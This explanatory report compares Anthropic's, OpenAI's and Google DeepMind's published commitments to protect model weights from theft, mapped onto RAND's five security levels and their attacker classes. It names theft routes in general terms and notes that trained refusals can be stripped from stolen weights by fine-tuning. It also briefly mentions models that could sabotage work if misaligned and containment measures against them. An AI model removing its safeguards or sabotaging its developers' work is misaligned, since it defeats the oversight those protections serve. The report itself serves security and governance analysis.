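# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to protecting model weights

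## Why model weights need protecting, and RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer starts with a network of arbitrary numbers, runs a huge amount of text and other data through it, and adjusts the numbers until the network gives useful answers. The final weights are stored in a file (terabytes in size for the largest models of 2024), and anyone with a copy can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, keep the weights of their most capable models private. Each has published a voluntary policy on severe risks, which includes how well it will guard those weights against theft.

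A company has commercial reasons to protect its model weights whatever its policy. The usual reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The report cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who stole the weights would pay that running cost but not the cost of training. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

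Theft of the weights also matters to the public, because it removes nearly all of the developer's safeguards against misuse. Most people use these models through the developer's own servers, which run the model and send back only its answers. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can also scan traffic for signs of misuse, close accounts, cap how much one customer may ask, or keep some abilities for users it has vetted. A thief avoids the scanning, account checks and caps because they are separate software on the company's servers. The refusals are trained into the weights, so the stolen copy still has them, but a thief can remove them with a little more training, known as fine-tuning.

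*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weight theft with the theft of research know-how. A stolen weight file works immediately, without further research, whereas a stolen training technique is worth little to a group that lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

The developer also cannot recover stolen weights, because the thief can make any number of copies and the developer has no way to disable them. According to RAND, this had already happened at least once by 2024, and arguably twice, to a model that was among the most capable of its time. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Legal remedies may help a little. Writing about weights that developers release on purpose, the US National Telecommunications and Information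 Administration (NTIA) observed that the effectiveness of a take-down request depends on the model's size, since people who run large models are more likely to rent space in commercial data centres. Requests to those data centres would not stop an intelligence service that runs the model in its own.

Weights are also easier to protect than the other ingredients of a model. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. Weights are stored in a file of several terabytes, which is slow to transfer and easy to notice during the transfer. Few employees need to read the whole file, so a company can let them use the model through an interface that makes copying the weights hard.

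Not every model needs strong protection. If a developer has already released a model's weights to the public, guarding its own copies achieves nothing. RAND described a "lively debate" about how far different models need securing, if at all. It took the decision to protect a model as given and limited its report to what that protection would require.

### Attackers and levels

Five researchers at RAND and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From the interviews and the literature, they listed 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting unpatched software, a reused password or a forgotten second copy of the file. Others involve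 bribing an employee, planting a spy among job applicants, tampering with a supplier's code or, at the extreme, taking over the building by military force. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods against real targets.

The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success against a technology company with ordinary defences, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Success means progress towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. Tricking staff into giving up access (social engineering) scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 for criminal syndicates. Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for a syndicate. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for everyone below the level of a state, 3 for a routine state operation and 5 for a state's top priorities. The table shows nine routes that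 are similarly closed to non-state attackers but open to at least some states, although the report's text gives the number as eight and its summary as "about a dozen". A company that plans only for criminals will leave these routes unguarded, and Nevo and colleagues warn that one open route is enough in most cases.

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one of five classes of attacker. RAND defines these classes by the people, time and money available to the attacker. The benchmark for each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

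| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
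| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields data while a chip works on it |
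| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equal to US rules for Top Secret material |

The steps between levels are uneven. From SL2 to SL3, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, and the defender must for the first time guard against its own staff. RAND left insiders out of SL2 even though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It grouped disgruntled employees with criminal gangs in SL3 because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

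SL4 requires a different kind of defence from SL3. RAND reasoned that a state agency may know of many software flaws that nobody else does, so the defender can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. It has to build the critical limits into specialised equipment and add more independent layers in case some fail, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

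### How far off SL5 was

For SL1 to SL4, RAND defined a system that "can likely thwart" the attacker in question. Its definition of SL5 was weaker, requiring a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations, and it said nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. RAND (2024) judged it infeasible to protect any model that serves customers over the internet from the most capable attackers. Some of the equipment did not exist. For example, RAND wanted a device that would hold the weights in sealed hardware and let only requests and answers through, as banks and others already do with cryptographic keys. It suggested that developing and installing such measures might take about five years, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

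RAND listed eight urgent steps for frontier developers, most of them feasible within about a year, and reported that the companies had not yet fully carried them out. The steps included gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running insider-threat programmes. These are among the benchmarks for SL2 and SL3, which suggests that in mid-2024 at least some leading developers fell short of SL3.

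*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a group that is drawing up a standard for the top level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. The standard gives engineers something to build to, but it does not show that anyone has met it.

RAND's account of its expert interviews suggests that the upper security levels deserve less confidence than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, but others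 called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed partly because the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record makes such attacks look rarer and harder than they are.

### Goals and benchmarks

Each RAND security level has a goal and a benchmark. The goal defines the level by whom the system should stop. The benchmark lists concrete measures that RAND and its experts estimate are the minimum for a system that meets the goal. For example, the goal of SL3 is "Likely thwarts cybercrime syndicates and insiders", and its benchmark includes copy-resistant interfaces and an insider-threat programme.

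A company could install every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights through a spare copy on a poorly protected research server. It could also stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop by different means and fail the checklist. RAND therefore warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. It intended them to help identify when a company's defences fall consistently short of what experts expect at a given level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attach much the same warning to their own levels in 2026.

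The warning is sound engineering advice, but it makes it harder to hold a company to its word. An auditor can check a list of measures, but nobody can directly check that a system would defeat a hundred state operatives working for a year. RAND conceded that deciding which real systems conform to a level is difficult and even controversial. So when a company mentions a RAND level, a reader needs to know whether it is adopting the goal, the benchmark or both.

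RAND scored the attacks as they stood in 2024 and marked several, including social engineering and password cracking, as liable to change very rapidly. If tools let ten people do what used to take a hundred, the goal becomes harder to reach but the 2024 list stays the same.

### The pattern the policies share

RAND devised its levels partly with company policies in mind. It noted that developers had begun to promise security in proportion to risk, but had not yet defined concrete plans for it. The three policies at issue here are these:

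- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, dates from September 2023, and the company rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and now in a second version from April 2025, has two thresholds of danger, High and Critical.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and now at version 3.1 from April 2026, pairs each of its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), with a recommended security level.

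Other AI developers have similar policies. METR, the research organisation that originated the idea in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine and provisions on weight security in eleven. A capability threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests its models for this ability. If a model has it, the policy requires both safeguards on use, such as refusals and monitoring, and security for the weights. METR points out that safeguards on use work only while the developer alone holds the weights.

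The main argument for tying security to thresholds is that strong security slows research and restricts who can work on what, which would be wasteful for a harmless model. The weakness of this approach is that a test can reveal a dangerous ability in a week, while the defences that RAND lists for SL5 may take years to build, and the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model has the ability. RAND advised companies that might need to reach several levels in a short time to start on the slow measures early, alongside those for the lower levels.

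## What each company promises, and its reasons

The three companies state their security promises differently. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND level for each of its thresholds. OpenAI has a security standard for High models but has not yet published one for Critical models. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to every developer, and mentions a RAND level only in the recommendations. Anthropic has since updated its policy to version 3.4 (July 2026), and OpenAI has announced a revision of its framework.

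### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a table with a row for each capability threshold. One column summarises what Anthropic expects to achieve regardless of its competitors. Another gives more ambitious recommendations for all frontier developers. These are the parts that bear on security:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
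|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls" | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, such as central control of third-party applications and software updates |
| Replaces the scarce specialists needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on who the likely attackers are |
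| Could sabotage high-stakes work if misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) | Risk Reports on the models' abilities and tendencies and on monitoring; nothing specific on theft | Internal barriers, code review and monitoring against sabotage by the AI; nothing specific on theft |
| Automates research in key fields, above all AI itself | "Moonshot" research on security against the best-resourced attackers; central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4"; limits on even the most privileged insiders |

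In the first row, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include a security standard that the company put into force in May 2025, meant to stop most attackers but not the most capable states. Anthropic may replace individual measures if the result is at least as robust, and it will publish updates in its Risk Reports, the assessments it issues every three to six months. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation for this row continuously, but it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

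The columns differ at the two thresholds that include SL4, the level meant to withstand routine state operations. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses. For automated research, it promises to fund and complete projects that look for unconventional ways to stop the strongest attackers, which it could do without finding a defence that works.

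A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if AI progress reached twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to speed up further.

Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 for the industry is conditional. Anthropic would set the level by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and developers or states inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. An agreement that covered the leading cyber powers could therefore reduce the security each developer needs. The recommendation also calls for controls on what employees, including the chief executive, can do with the models.

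### Why Anthropic does not promise SL4 on its own

Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The first version committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Anthropic now describes this as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. If one stops to build defences while the others continue with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The one that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research, and the world may end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

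Anthropic might not want to promise SL4 unconditionally, because a developer cannot install the specialised hardware in a few weeks. A company that promised SL4 by the time its models could automate research might have to choose between a long halt and a broken promise, and would be tempted to weaken the standard shortly before missing it. With two columns, Anthropic can leave the demanding standard in place and report how far it falls short. It has promised to discuss in each Risk Report whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the matching recommendation. It has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models make Anthropic's share of the total risk small.

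Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry column. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
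- **All the competitors are careful.** If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay as needed until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If the measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

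None of the three commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, because Anthropic thinks a lone pause would do harm in that case. Such a case is likely, and it would give a state several comparable models to steal. The first two commitments also don't cover the threshold for novel weapons, even though Anthropic recommends SL4 there too. The company expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It remains free to pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

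Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each safety level required, but Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models. It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument has to cover. OpenAI chooses safeguards in a similar way, but postpones more decisions about the standard for its most dangerous models.

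### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that speed for several months.

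OpenAI requires security controls while a High model is still in development, but most safeguards against misuse can wait until release. This makes sense because a thief can steal the weights before release. In the self-improvement category, security is the only safeguard that OpenAI's framework requires at High. OpenAI groups the required security practices under six headings, from threat modelling to independent audits, and does not refer to RAND's security levels.

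For a Critical model, OpenAI requires the full set of safeguards during development, even if it does not intend to release the model. In each of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not describe these safeguards, list the controls, or specify which attackers they would have to stop. It has only a general requirement that the approach withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, as well as a misaligned model. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one.

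The first such model arrived before the update. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It was introducing stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. That post covers people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised actions, but not theft of the weights. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra (*Safety overview*, 2026).

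In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise the framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs. Version 2 remains the published policy, so OpenAI has a Critical model on the market but has not published a Critical standard for protecting its weights.

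### The case for leaving the measures to internal review

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff first identify the plausible ways a given model could lead to such harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and a result that would count as good enough. OpenAI applies a similar method to security, starting from the ways an attacker could get in.

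The findings go into a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

A fixed list goes out of date as attackers' tools improve, but this procedure starts from current threats, so it can require measures that nobody thought of when the policy was written. It also lets a company respond quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, and by the next day it was tightening controls and pausing work, without first having to amend a policy.

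A detailed public list may also help attackers. Anthropic's policy page still carries an October 2024 outline of its security plans, in which the company explained that it had kept the description general to avoid compromising its defences (Anthropic, 2026). The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the review. Outsiders who know only that the panel found the risk sufficiently minimised cannot tell which attackers it considered or how much risk it accepted.

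### Google DeepMind's level for each threshold

Of the three policies, only Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs every main threshold with a named security level and a reason for it.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model does | Recommended level | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Theft could be highly damaging because some of these threats are hard to defend against, but the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights from a well-defended company |
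| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make the cost of higher security to innovation hard to justify |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself, which counts against costly security |
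| AI research acceleration 1 | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI, but much of the acceleration would come from the surrounding systems and not the weights alone |
| AI research automation 1 | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far greater abilities, which could be catastrophic, so exceptional security is worth a substantial cost to innovation |

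Google DeepMind's level numbers refer to the goals of RAND's security levels, not to RAND's lists of measures. Google DeepMind added Security Level 2+, which is RAND SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Each recommendation is the minimum Google DeepMind thinks the whole field should apply, and the company notes that its own security may often exceed it.

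The reasons come from weighing the damage a theft could do against the thief's likely skill, society's other defences, and the cost of security. They are more informative than a security level alone, because a reader can dispute each step. For instance, the argument about weapons relies on the assumption that whoever steals the model will be the one to use it. A skilled group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a terrorist with no hacking ability could then get a copy. Security Level 2+ partly addresses this risk because it includes measures against well-resourced criminals, but a state could also pass the weights on.

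Google DeepMind's case for 2+ in cybersecurity depends on how fast defenders can adapt, but the company does not estimate how long that would take. Defenders can use similar models to find and repair the flaws that a stolen model would exploit, as OpenAI also hopes they will with Astra. However, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A thief could use such a model immediately, while repairs take time to reach every computer. Google DeepMind's framework has no higher cyber threshold that would raise the recommendation, whereas OpenAI's calls for a halt at Critical until a suitable standard exists. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks.

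The framework does not quantify the harm to innovation either. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of it. OpenAI said that isolating its research systems more strictly brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The measures were meant mainly to contain the models rather than to prevent theft, but they restrict network access and privileges much as protections for weights do.

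Google DeepMind also tries to act before a model reaches a threshold. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each Critical Capability Level so that a model does not pass the level unnoticed between rounds of testing. An alert leads to a response plan, which will usually include the security measures. OpenAI likewise starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. A warning of about one testing cycle may be enough to tighten access rules, but it is little time to reach SL4. Anthropic's early research projects are better suited to reaching SL4, if they succeed.

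### What one company's security achieves in a weak field

Google DeepMind asks "the frontier AI field as a whole" to adopt SL4 for automated AI research. It believes all its recommended levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and "of limited social utility if not". It argues that the security itself may achieve little, because a thief who cannot get one company's weights can take similar ones from another, whereas Anthropic's argument about pauses concerns what a careful company loses by slowing down. OpenAI accepts a version of Google DeepMind's argument in a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

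Security becomes more valuable as other companies adopt it, but saying it is "only effective" if everyone does is too strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that three companies have equally capable models and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of getting at least one is 87.5 percent. If one company makes theft impossible, the chance falls only to 75 percent. If the other two had already cut their own risk to 10 percent each, the same improvement would reduce the chance from 59.5 percent to 19 percent. In practice, a state that can break into one company can probably break into a similar one, so a lone effort helps even less than this example suggests.

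The argument for waiting on others also depends on the models being interchangeable. If one company is clearly ahead, a thief who takes a competitor's weights does not get the same abilities. Anthropic allows for this in its first commitment in Appendix A, though only for models that can automate AI research. Google allows for it indirectly, since it would consider less security for a model that is not meaningfully different from publicly available ones with weaker protection. The argument is therefore weakest for the company with the most capable model, which is also the company a state has most reason to attack.

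Both companies want other developers to take similar measures, but only Anthropic describes how that might happen. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Where governments do this through regulation, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries do not compete by lowering them. It suggests that, until then, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work under voluntary agreements.

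## How specific the promises are, and which RAND level they reach

A company can make a security promise specific by naming the attackers it means to stop, the measures it will use, or both. Anthropic has published both for its ASL-3 standard. Google DeepMind takes most of its attacker categories from RAND and gives sample measures. OpenAI lists measures but does not specify how capable an attacker those measures must stop.

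### The attackers and controls in ASL-3

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic activated the standard when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers it covers: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees (with a large exception), and state programmes that attack many targets with familiar techniques. The standard does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about.

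The exception for employees dates from May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the standard. The standard still covers "basic" insider risk, which comes from employees with no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insider risk, which comes from anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The label is misleading because it depends on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer with standing access counts as sophisticated.

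Anthropic left out the strongest outside groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That is plausible for the danger that led Anthropic to activate ASL-3, which was that a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, because a state weapons programme already has better experts. But the argument does not apply to an employee with access, who may have no use for the model but could sell it to someone who does.

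Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and highlighted four of them. To access the weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically. The fourth control, which Anthropic considers more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

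This last control slows theft because the weights are such a large file. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte file in under six hours. At one megabyte a second, the copy would take 23 days, giving the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and did not publish the rate. It hoped to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

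Anthropic openly reports some limits. In the standard, it expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, and the actual figure was 5.2 percent, including people in related roles. The remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which matters because a thief could exploit a single exception despite the other hundred controls.

In a 2026 risk report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its security processes, as well as in training, monitoring and evaluation. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but wrote that such a standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

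Anthropic revised the appendix on weight security in its August 2026 Risk Report. A commentary on the blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the models' hacking abilities were the main reason for changes throughout the report, including that appendix, even though Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The commentary also says Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, though with less conviction than before, and gives the same rating to the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons, with substantial uncertainty.

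Those are the two areas in which Anthropic recommends SL4 to the whole industry. A low rating does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4. A company can rate a risk low because its models are not yet capable enough to pose it, or because it thinks misuse is unlikely, without claiming anything about whether a state agency could steal its weights.

### What Google DeepMind adds to SL2

Before April 2026, Google DeepMind recommended plain SL2 for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm, as a GovAI researcher notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the current version. Google DeepMind now recommends Security Level 2+ for them. Google gives these examples of what the "+" may include:

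- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, including the skilled and persistent groups that often work for states
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

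The reviewer thinks the change is especially valuable because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. But these are only examples, so Google DeepMind could claim to meet 2+ without any particular one.

Google adopts RAND's goals without the benchmarks, and justifies this in a footnote by quoting RAND's warning about the benchmarks. It also expects the measures for each level to change substantially. Google can therefore adapt its levels to stronger attackers, but outsiders have nothing concrete to check.

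RAND has no level 2+, so Google had to write at least part of the goal for that level itself. RAND's SL3 goal is a system that "likely thwarts" criminal syndicates and insiders. Google's extra measures for 2+ only have to "address risks" from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which sets no standard for how well the measures must work. A background check, for example, addresses the risk from insiders even if it catches very few of them.

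### OpenAI's required practices

For a model that reaches High, OpenAI requires security practices under six headings:

- Threat modelling: work out how internal and external adversaries could get at the models, and keep the analysis up to date.
- Defence in depth: use overlapping barriers, such as data-centre security, separate networks and encryption, and trust no user or device by default.
- Access management: give staff only the access their jobs require, insist on multifactor login from managed devices, and log and review who gets in.
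- Secure development and supply chain: test and review code, vet suppliers, and require more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure.
- Operational security: monitor systems around the clock, repair known flaws, and hire or invite people to attack the company's systems.
- Auditing and transparency: have outside auditors check the controls regularly, and publish summaries of the findings.

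Most of this is normal practice at a well-run technology company. Requiring extra approval for access would directly hinder a dishonest employee, but this measure is optional, since access to a High model "may require additional approvals".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the High standard "super vague". For both misuse and misalignment, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which the analysis says would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability and so isn't specific to High. It also argues that nobody can judge how secure a company is from principles such as limiting access to what each job requires. Two companies could both follow that principle, and a criminal gang might still be able to rob only one of them.

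OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives a little more detail than the earlier policy that defines High and Critical. It lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. These protections address the threat from a lone employee, which the earlier policy does not.

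### Placing the standards on RAND's scale

Google DeepMind names RAND levels for its two AI research thresholds, so only 2+ still has to be matched to a RAND level. Anthropic names SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry. Its ASL-3 standard, in version 2.2 of the policy, cites RAND's report and several other security guides as guidance "where appropriate", but does not mention a RAND level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers only to general security standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, which do not grade a company by the attackers it can stop.

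Judging by the attackers each level covers, ASL-3 appears to fall between SL2 and SL3, although this is an inference and not Anthropic's own claim. SL2 should stop one capable hacker who is looking for an easy target. ASL-3 goes further because it also covers organised cybercrime groups, which RAND places at SL3. But SL3 should also stop employees with access, whom ASL-3 excludes. ASL-3 covers some state programmes but is still far from SL4, which has to withstand a hundred specialists working for a year.

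Security Level 2+ also falls between SL2 and SL3, but for a different reason. It is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders, including staff with access, much as SL3 is, but its measures fall short of SL3. Google describes its Level 3 as 2+ with further measures to prevent "unilateral access", harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. A company at 2+ may therefore have an insider-risk team and background checks but no technical barrier that stops one trusted employee from acting alone.

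Anthropic requires two-person approval and limits outgoing data. Google DeepMind adds these kinds of measures at Level 3, and RAND lists hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. Yet Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop an employee with access. Neither standard ranks clearly above the other, because ASL-3 has stronger published controls against a lone insider but 2+ has the wider aim.

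OpenAI's High standard cannot be matched to a RAND level in the same way. "External and internal adversaries" could mean anyone from a resentful contractor to an intelligence service, and the listed practices are consistent with SL2 or a much higher level. OpenAI's actual defences may be as good as its competitors', but the policy does not commit the company to any particular level.

### A model that can do the researchers' work

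The differences between the companies' promises matter most for the model a state would most want to steal, such as one that can do all the work of its developer's AI research staff at about the same cost.

| Company | What it requires of itself | What it recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research projects on stronger security; central logs of critical AI development; upkeep of ASL-3 protections, under its separate weapons threshold | Security roughly in line with SL4 for all developers, depending on the likely attackers; limits on the most privileged insiders | Which level Anthropic itself will reach, and when |
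| OpenAI | At High, the six groups of practices; at Critical, a halt to development until it has specified a Critical standard | No RAND level | Whether this model is High or Critical; what the Critical standard contains |
| Google DeepMind | A judgement that its security is adequate, if development or release is to continue | SL4 for the whole field | The exact measures; whether a lower level would be adequate |

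None of the three companies unconditionally requires SL4 for this model. Anthropic would hold itself to a higher standard only if it were clearly ahead or all its competitors were careful, according to Appendix A of its policy.

To accept the risk, Google DeepMind must either reach the recommended level or "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If several companies reached the threshold together and the others had only ASL-3 or similar security, Google DeepMind could decide that less than SL4 was enough. SL4 is the most precise figure in any of the policies, but Google DeepMind does not have to meet it.

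OpenAI's obligations depend heavily on whether it classifies the model as Critical. It describes that level as "fully automated AI R&D", which fits the example, but the first of its two tests requires a superhuman model, and one that only equals the staff is not obviously superhuman. The model could also qualify under the second test, a fivefold speed-up, which thousands of copies might well produce. But OpenAI calls that test a "lagging indicator", so the weights could be worth stealing for months before the results confirmed the speed-up. During that time, OpenAI's policy might require only the High practices.

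### How much more the companies could disclose

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C in its *AI Safety Index*. The grades cover each framework as a whole, so they are weak evidence about weight security.

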